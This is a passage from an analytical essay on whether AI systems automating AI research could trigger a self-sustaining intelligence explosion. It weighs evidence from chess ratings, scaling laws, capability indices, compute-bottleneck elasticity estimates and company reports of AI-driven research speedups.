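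- let each copy reason for longer before it answers;
- search for better algorithms, which would improve every copy it runs afterwards.

The return on extra copies is the easiest to estimate, because ten copies do ten times as much work when the work divides neatly among them. The returns on the other uses depend on how ability grows with computing power. Researchers have studied this relationship in brains, chess programs and, more recently, language models.

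### Quantity, speed, size and quality

Yudkowsky discussed the returns on each kind of investment separately in 2013, and his remarks imply a ranking, with quantity at the bottom, size and speed in the middle, and quality, meaning better algorithms, at the top. He thought that science scaled "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. The profession had grown enormously, yet he saw no more relative change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He valued speed more, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones, but he pointed out that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons. He admitted he knew relatively little about the returns on size.

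Yudkowsky's main example of weak returns on the quantity of brainpower was a chess game that Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part at some point, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. His brain had about 10^14 connections between neurons, while the team's brains had about 10^18 in total. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions, and conceded that this weakened the evidence substantially.

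The game is also better evidence about people than about AI. Most of the voters were much weaker players than Kasparov, and they could share their analysis only in writing. Copies of the best AI would all be as good as the original, and could share their findings more completely. Yudkowsky made this point himself, to show that human groups waste much of their brainpower. By a simple count, humanity's brains perform about 10^26 operations per second. But few people are scientists, and those who are spend years in school, sleep at night and often duplicate each other's work. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applies to improving AI. If he was right, quantity deserves its low ranking for people but may deserve a higher one for AIs.

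His evidence on size came from human evolution. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees. If enlarging an ape's brain fourfold were enough to produce a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection. He concluded that most of the difference lay in the brain's algorithms. Human intelligence also evolved without a hundredfold increase in brain size, which he took as evidence against the view that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware.

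He also argued from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 percent. If extra thinking were of little use, or extra neurons added little thinking, the brain should shrink and leave the energy to other organs. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional neurons more valuable, much as more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

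This reasoning supports the idea that hardware and algorithms make each other more useful, but it does not show by how much. Brain size and algorithms changed together over millions of years, so we cannot learn from fossils what a larger brain would have achieved with the same algorithms. Comparisons among living people don't help much either, because childhood nutrition could affect both brain size and measured IQ, which correlate at about 0.3.

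Language makes the evidence from evolution even harder to interpret, because much of humanity's advantage over chimpanzees comes from knowledge that people have passed on and built up across large populations and many generations. A larger brain might not repeat that gain. Yudkowsky replied that humans may have gained only a small part of the possible benefit, since they can't copy skills directly from one brain to another. He also found it implausible that minds had already passed every major threshold in their development. These are reasons to expect minds better than ours, but they don't show that more computing power would produce them.

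### Chess ratings and computing power

Chess provides better data, because researchers can count the positions a program examines and rate how well it plays. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, followed chess programs from 1957 to 2019, as the computing power they used grew about 100-million-fold. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration also showed fixed gains from each tenfold increase. Three-day weather predictions, for example, improved by a third of a degree each time.

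Computing power statistically explained 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings, which seems to contradict Yudkowsky's high ranking of algorithms. But algorithms and computers improved over the same decades, so some of the gains attributed to hardware may have come from better programs. Thompson and colleagues also cite a finding that a modern program could have matched Kasparov on a single desktop computer from 1994, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later. Still, Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed alone, so most of the 242 points probably came from hardware.

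Kasparov made up for his slower search with the quality of his judgment. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, while Yudkowsky estimated that Kasparov examined about two. But Kasparov used a large part of his brain to judge each position, so the two were much closer in total computation than in positions examined, and Kasparov may even have done more.

The gains from computing power in chess are linear only in rating points. In terms of the odds of winning, 242 points is a factor of 10^(242/400), or about 4, ignoring draws. A program's odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow roughly as

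odds ∝ (computing power)^0.6.

A thousand times as much computing power adds 726 rating points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 65. Returns diminish on this measure, since the odds grow more slowly than the computing power, but far less steeply than if the odds grew logarithmically.

### What training compute buys

With language models, researchers can vary the computing power while keeping the algorithm fixed, which fossils and historical chess records do not allow. They summarize the results in scaling laws, formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as developers train it with more computation. The best-known version, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, is

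error = c + a/N^0.34 + b/D^0.28.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and a, b and c are constants. Even a perfect model would have an error of c, because text is partly unpredictable. Multiplying the parameters by ten roughly halves the second term, and multiplying the data by ten roughly halves the third. Doing both takes a hundred times as much computation.

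A model that predicts text slightly better may be much better at research, or hardly better at all. Tests of ability are more informative, but any single test covers only a narrow range, because it is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests by placing them on the same scale as the models. They assumed that

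score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − B))),

where C is the model's capability, B is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. They then found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method with more convenient units. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI.

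The index rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues put the slope at about 6.5. They define capability as e^ECI and measure its percentage growth for each 1 percent increase in training compute, so the logarithm must be natural. Doubling training compute therefore adds about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase adds about 15.

This slope may be too steep, because the later models in the comparison generally had better software as well as more computing power. Ho and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, which shared a training recipe and differed in scale. Converted into index points, their average slope is about 4 to 5, or roughly 10 points for a tenfold increase in computing power. The sample is small, with four models in each generation, and the steepest slope was 1.7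 times the shallowest.

A lower slope would make self-sustaining acceleration harder to reach. Cunningham and colleagues calculated the 15 percent threshold by dividing 1 by a slope of 6.5. With a slope of 4 to 5, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by 20 to 25 percent. They estimate that each point raises it by 9 percent for recent models.

### Why a logarithmic score does not settle the question

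Developers have to multiply training compute by ten for each additional 10 to 15 points, which resembles the logarithmic returns of the fizzle scenario. But the straight line depends on the index's units. Under the formula behind the index, each equal step in capability multiplies the odds of success on a given test (the share scored divided by the share missed) by the same factor, as equal steps in Elo points do. An AI could therefore improve exponentially by some practical measure and still produce a straight line on the index.

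One practical measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that it grows in proportion to e^(3.69C). In their units, capability rises by 0.168 each time training compute is e times as large, so

time horizon ∝ (training compute)^(3.69 × 0.168) = (training compute)^0.62.

With ten times as much training compute, an AI can complete tasks about four times as long. The factor for the odds in chess is similar, but only by coincidence. The relationship is approximate, but it shows that a fixed gain on the index can mean a proportional gain in useful work.

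Research output might grow faster or more slowly than the time horizon. An AI that can work for a month without losing track might make discoveries that no number of one-day projects would produce. But if discoveries are getting much harder to find, work that takes four times as long might yield only slightly more. Cunningham and colleagues say the best evidence would come from randomized trials that measure how much additional capability raises researchers' productivity. Such trials would avoid the question of units by measuring research directly.

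Longer reasoning makes the slope still harder to interpret. According to *Frontier Lag*, the index uses a model's best score on each test across all settings, including how long the model reasons. Comparing the index with training compute can therefore credit training with gains that came from computing power used while answering. In Ho and colleagues' data, all the models that set new records after October 2024 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

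The frontier of capability also rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at 0.69 units a year compared with 0.35. The change appears to have started several months before the first reasoning models came out, so they may not have caused all of it. When Ho and colleagues tried the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38 percent of the time.

### Better models or more copies

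Another way to value a better model is to ask how many extra copies of the old one would do the same work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the formula

effective AI labor = C^γ × K,

where C is again e^ECI, K is the computing power used to run the AI, and γ measures the value of capability relative to copies. They put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, based partly on a 2023 Epoch AI study of how developers can reach the same performance with more training or with more computation afterwards. One extra index point is then worth 16 to 35 percent more copies. At 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, a training run ten times as large is worth about 10 to 90 times as many copies.

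In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a less favorable figure from the same Epoch AI study. Developers can reduce the compute needed to run a model of a given ability by training a small model for longer, or by training it to imitate a larger one. A tenfold reduction takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute. At that rate, a training run ten times as large lets developers run only about 3 to 10 times as many copies.

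Both figures could be correct if trading computation between training and running a model becomes less efficient the further a developer goes in either direction. The evidence is also old, and Cunningham and colleagues obtained their range by dividing results from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

The most pessimistic estimate of returns to chip research is 1.0 if larger training runs bring no benefit. If doubling training compute is worth between half a doubling and two doublings of copies, the estimate rises to between 1.5 and 3, and even the low end of that range is above the threshold.

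The trade-off also gives some support to ranking quantity low. If a developer had equal amounts of computing power for training and for running models, the figures more favorable to training imply that a tenfold increase in training compute would help at least as much as a tenfold increase in running compute, but the less favorable figures imply that running extra copies would be at least as valuable as more training.

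### Capability and efficiency

If a given improvement in a model is always worth a fixed increase in the number of copies, then enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli, an author at GovAI, finds this implausible for AI research. The usual assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

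Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips are fixed, and doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another.

Let L be the amount of human research labor, and X the amount of AI labor that the chips can supply at the current level of efficiency. As before, f is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task replaces another. Research capacity cannot exceed either of these limits:

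L + X

L / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

The first is all the labor available, human and artificial. The second is the most people could achieve with unlimited AI help, given the tasks only they can do. At the central value of σ, 0.61, the exponent is about 2.6, so if AI can do half the tasks, research capacity cannot exceed about six times what people could achieve alone.

The following table applies the full formula from Tadepalli. It gives research capacity as a multiple of what people could achieve without AI.

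| AI labor compared with human labor | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times as much | 4.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 times as much | 5.5 | 68 | 100 |
| 999 times as much | 5.8 | 210 | 960 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, raising AI labor from 9 to 999 times human labor increases research capacity by less than 40 percent, because people must still do the other half. Greater capability also stops helping beyond a point. With AI labor at 9 times human labor, an AI that could do 99 percent of the tasks instead of 90 percent would leave total capacity at 10 times that of people alone, because the same computing power would have to cover more tasks.

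Gains in efficiency act like population growth, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. Without these gains, the AI population would stay the same size while discoveries became harder, and progress would slow. AI would also need to keep becoming more capable, or the tasks that only people can do would eventually limit progress.

For progress to keep accelerating, efficiency returns and capability returns both have to be above 1, so the outcome depends on the lower of the two. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labor doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles for the same increase in effort.

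In this model, automation speeds up as AI improves, so research can accelerate even though AI never takes over every task, as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough. By contrast, growth is only steady in Aghion and colleagues' example of an economy that never finishes automating.

### How task lengths produced the estimates

Tadepalli estimated efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff at leading AI companies. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 as continuous rates, which gives returns of 1.07. The efficiency rate is a weighted average of four disputed rates of software progress, with half the weight on one based on the falling cost of running open models. Equal weights would lower the average to 0.79 and the returns to 0.92, so whether the estimate is above or below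 the threshold depends on the weighting.

Capability was harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 kinds of task, but it published only overall shares. Tadepalli used task length as a substitute, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer.

The calculation starts with 96 tasks from METR's tests for which METR had timed skilled people. Above four hours, the share of working time that belongs to tasks longer than T falls roughly as T^(−1.31). Each doubling of AI's time horizon therefore takes over 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60 percent, of the work that only people could do before. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled every 131 days, a continuous rate of 1.93 a year. About 46 percent of that growth came from software, and only this part would continue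 with a fixed amount of computing power. Capability returns are then

(1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45.

The numerator is the rate at which the share of work left to people shrinks. Dividing it by 0.39, which is 1 − σ, gives the growth in the limit on research. The 0.86 is again the growth of research staff.

This puts capability well above the threshold, but the evidence is thin. Only 15 of the tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, while important research projects can last months. Fitting the curve only to tasks longer than one hour lowers the exponent from 1.31 to 0.52, which would reduce capability returns to about 1.4. METR also chose its tasks to test AI, not to represent the work of an AI company. The tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. If AI often fails at short tasks because the goal is vague, longer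 time horizons will lead to less automation of research than the calculation implies.

To allow for uncertainty in all the inputs, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

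Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

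The model's division between capability and efficiency does not fully capture what Yudkowsky meant by quality. If AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, in the model this only raises its efficiency at that task, so enough mediocre work on the task can still replace excellent work. The model leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by AI with far better judgment than any human researcher.

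The model also includes computing power only for running AI researchers, not for training their successors or testing their ideas. A real company with a fixed stock of chips would have to divide it among all three uses, so it would have the AI labor in the table only if it set aside enough computing power to run the researchers.

Growth in hardware would help most with efficiency, the weaker side of the estimate, because doubling the number of chips that run AI researchers adds as much AI labor as doubling the researchers' efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the world's AI computing capacity, including the surge of 2023. Chip sales have grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, but this still matches Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth. If the stock of installed chips kept growing at either rate, AI labor could keep expanding quickly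 even with efficiency returns below 1, though the expansion would then depend on a continuing supply of new chips.

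## Whether AI research can accelerate without more chips

AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think, because they often can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it. If experiments are the bottleneck, a company could have millions of AI researchers that spend most of their time waiting for results. But a software explosion could run for a long time on existing chips if careful thought can replace many of the experiments.

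### How far labor can replace compute

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. Aghion and colleagues used one to combine the tasks in an economy. Here the inputs are research labor L, human or artificial, and experiment compute K, and the output F is effective research effort:

F = [a K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

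The number a is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a).

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights, and a company has 1,000 times as much research labor as before but the same compute. With σ at 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets are −1, and effective research effort rises by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or just under 2. With σ at 0.8 it rises about 8-fold, and with σ at 1 about 32-fold.

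| Research labor, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8× | 2.7× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100 times | 2.0× | 5.3× | 10× | 30× |
| 1,000 times | 2.0× | 8.3× | 32× | 270× |
| Unlimited | 2× | 16× | No limit | No limit |

When σ is below 1, small differences in it matter a great deal. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 16 when σ is 0.8 but 512 when σ is 0.9. The ceiling also depends on the weights, and at σ = 0.8 it falls from 16 to about 5 if compute has a weight of two-thirds instead of a half.

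Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a software explosion. They assumed that AI can do everything a human researcher does and that the company gets no more chips. In the notation used earlier, their conditions are:

| σ | Condition for a software explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 1/(1−a) |
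| Below 1 | β below 0 |

The last condition is extremely demanding, since under it even a fixed human workforce would produce an explosion. The middle condition is also harder to meet than it looks. If companies spend their money efficiently, the weight on labor equals its share of research spending, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. That would require r to be above 3. (Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 for software already includes a deduction for experiment compute, so it needs to pass only the ordinary threshold of 1.)

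A ceiling on research effort still allows a burst of progress. Suppose that software efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling every year (r = 1), and that a company then got unlimited AI researchers but no more chips. With σ at 0.8 and equal weights, research effort would jump 16-fold. Software would improve about 19-fold in the first year but only 2-fold in the second, because improvements would keep getting harder to find while effort no longer grew. With σ at 0.5, software would improve only slightly more than its usual threefold in the first year.

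### Evidence from AI companies' budgets

Economists usually take σ from studies of other industries. One often-cited estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, but AI research may not have much in common with manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly from how AI companies' spending responded to prices.

If companies choose the cheapest combination of inputs, then

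ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant.

If wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, a company would use 100 times as much compute per researcher with σ at 2, but only about three times as much with σ at 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu collected yearly figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, fewer than 30 observations in all. They took wages from financial statements where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using at the time.

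Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make labor an excellent substitute for compute. But as companies train larger models, they may also need larger experiments to learn anything useful. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that replaces compute with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

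The two versions lead to opposite answers because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Measured per operation, compute was getting cheaper relative to researchers, so the companies were apparently replacing labor with it. If the unit is a frontier-scale experiment instead, compute was getting more expensive relative to researchers, and its growing share of the budget suggests that the companies couldn't do without it.

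Whitfill and Wu saw a case for each version. The first uses better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed greatly. Both estimates held up in most of their checks, but the first fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices in another way. They described this result as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the threshold and, with equal weights, implies a ceiling of around 300-fold.

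The weakest part of the data is research compute. AI companies rarely publish it, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training each year. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run constant in their data, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

### Where the research compute goes

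The one-third figure came from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two. Epoch AI combined them, adjusted for the fact that OpenAI spread its research costs over several years, and got about $5 billion for research and development. It then estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5, cost only about $500 million in total.

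Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final training runs at 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. They found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public, with final runs taking 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the actual computation is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending.

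On these figures, OpenAI had about nine times as much compute for everything else as for final training runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed it had a third as much. This error would not affect their estimates if the ratio had stayed the same throughout, but there is little reason to think it did. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, while Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

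These budgets show only how much companies value experiments at present prices and with present staff, not that experiments must be the bottleneck. A company with a thousand times as many researchers might design each experiment far more carefully and get the same information from a tenth as many experiments.

### Why experiments might not hold research back

Tom Davidson made the fullest case for this possibility in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts from the usual economic estimates, which put σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. With equal weights and fixed compute, he calculates, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could then speed up AI software progress by at most 2 to 100 times, depending on σ. The manufacturing figure of 0.7 gives a ceiling of about 6 times. Davidson considers any ceiling below 10 implausible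 because such researchers could have better ideas, test them on smaller models, stop unpromising experiments early, and make every part of the software more efficient. He therefore thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which implies a ceiling of at least 32 times.

This argument relies on Davidson's judgment and his conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling. His criticisms of the economic estimates are easier to check. In the data behind those estimates, the ratio of labor to capital typically varied by a factor of about two, whereas a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher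 at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

He also argues that σ is higher in the long run, because companies learn to organize production around whichever input is plentiful. A factory might take decades to do this, but AI researchers who think very fast could reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks. Progress also doesn't have to come from large experiments if companies can find enough improvements elsewhere, such as in the tools and instructions that surround a model.

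Davidson's most important reply is that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1.

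One objection is that companies need experiments near the size of their largest models, and better software does not let them run more of those. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of frontier-scale experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. Software progress did not slow down over that period, as it should have if these experiments were the bottleneck.

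This answer is strong only if the measured progress came from research, but larger training runs may have produced much of it on their own by making old ideas more valuable.

Davidson concludes that a shortage of compute would probably not stop a software explosion early but could well stop it later, after AI labor had grown by several orders of magnitude. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a hundred-thousandfold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. Epoch AI gives a 15 percent chance of a similar gain.

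### Algorithms that work only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested where the gains in training efficiency came from. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues replaced the improvements in a small modern transformer with older methods, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. Together, they made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times.

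Other innovations that the researchers did not test, such as better data, might bring the total to about 76-fold. The earlier study had found an improvement nearly 300 times as large as this total for small models.

Scale could explain most of the gap. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, while the smaller improvements made since 2017 helped about equally at every size. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the typical notable model of 2023, which was trained with about 10^22 operations.

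| Source of the gain | Gain at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× |

The first two rows account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and both gains depend on the size of the training run. In a run of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold. That would be slower than Moore's Law, which gives about 32-fold in ten years.

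These results also show how misleading a growth rate for software can be. Suppose a company invents nothing new but trains ever larger versions of one improved kind of transformer, which is always twice as efficient as the ordinary kind. Its efficiency seems to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but does not grow when compared with ordinary transformers.

Cunningham and colleagues show what this could do to a software explosion with a deliberately extreme example. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms, and suppose that a model's capability is

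min(A, T) × T.

If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds no more, because the company doesn't have enough compute to benefit. AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but capability would stop rising until more chips arrived.

A shortage of compute could also prevent researchers from recognizing good ideas, because an idea that would greatly improve a large model may look unremarkable in a small one. The reverse also happens. Epoch AI recounts that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

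Cunningham and colleagues accept the evidence that past progress favored large scale, but suggest this was because companies expected to have much more compute every year. Companies therefore looked for algorithms that would make good use of the added compute, and had no reason to look for ones that get more out of a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, or if a company asked its AI researchers to improve a model without any more of it, the search might shift to this second kind of algorithm and find improvements there. University laboratories, which can't afford large training runs, already do some of this work.

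This reply is reasonable, and it also fits the history of chips, where engineers turned to parallel processors once they could no longer raise the clock rate. But it is a guess about improvements nobody has found yet. Epoch AI's essay on software progress argues, more pessimistically, that if large gains at fixed compute were easy to find, companies would probably have found them already, since such gains would have saved them a great deal of money.

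Some evidence suggests that progress doesn't always need larger training runs. The same essay points out that models improved considerably in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and it credits better data for most of the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data, and their study does not cover reasoning models or anything else invented after 2023. They also extrapolated their figures for large models from small ones.

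### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how much research effort actually rises when AI improves. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is above 1:

returns to research × increase in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1.

Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the first number is 1. With the third at 6.5, the second has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, which is the threshold mentioned earlier.

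To estimate the actual value, they compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers more productive, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its own staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. If the whole gain came with those 16 points, then

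ln 4 / 16 = 1.386 / 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the result falls to 4 percent per point. Research effort also rises less than staff productivity, because experiments don't speed up just because the people running them do. With σ at 1 and labor making up a third of the cost, making researchers four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which works out to 3 percent per point.

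The comparison could also be wrong in the opposite direction, because the 9 percent is an average over more than a year and the gain per point was probably rising. If productivity had risen from twofold to fourfold over only the last four points, the latest gain would be ln 2 / 4, or 17 percent per point, above the threshold.

The threshold depends on how fast software improves. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold gain per year. If research inputs still only tripled each year, returns to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below even the 9 percent estimate. But inputs have probably grown faster than that recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Because software progress and input growth are both so uncertain, the calculation can't show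 whether the threshold is still ahead, but it does show which measurements would.

### What companies report about AI's contribution

The best way to measure AI's effect on productivity would be to compare people who use it with people who don't, but this has become difficult. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial with programmers, many now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones who benefited least, so the results would have understated the speedup. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also couldn't reliably say how long each task had taken.

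Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's impressions. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected the multiplier to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew from earlier studies that people tend to overrate the help they get from AI. Reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were not detailed enough.

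Records of what people do are less subjective. Anthropic has reported that its engineers each add about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, since AI makes it easy to write code of little value. In a note published by METR, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents have more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers.

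OpenAI's researchers are also using far more AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart showing that the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the researchers' total use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, was doubling roughly every month. At $600 a day, a year of 250 working days would cost $150,000 per researcher. OpenAI presumably thinks the help is worth a good deal, although a company that sells AI has other reasons to use it heavily.

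AI now contributes to research decisions as well as code. Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. The company also reports that AI does 26 percent of research with only high-level supervision, which also suggests that AI contributes to decisions.

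The most useful recent estimate that directly measures the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data, staff interviews and unreleased models' test scores. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup, mostly by helping human researchers. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

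METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, so a large increase in AI labor seems to have sped up progress without a matching increase in the growth of training compute. If extra labor were useless without extra frontier-scale experiments, as a σ of zero implies, the speedup would be hard to explain. The finding fits σ = 1 much better. With equal weights on labor and compute, researchers who were four times as productive would double the pace of progress. This matches the two figures, but they are too uncertain for the match to be strong evidence.

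However, Anthropic was not short of chips during this period. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the company's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The doubled pace is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### Experiments that could settle the question

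A company could measure σ by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of research labor and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but note that it would be expensive. Using AI researchers instead of people would make it cheaper. An even cheaper method would be to ask the company's research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

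The managers' answers would probably not settle much, because doubling one input is too small a change. With equal weights, twice as much labor raises research effort by a factor of 1.33 if σ is 0.5, 1.41 if σ is 1, and 1.46 if σ is 2, and no manager could tell these apart. With 100 times as much labor, the factors are 2, 10 and 30, which even a crude measurement would distinguish. Companies can run a trial of that size with AI agents, though they could never have hired enough people for one.

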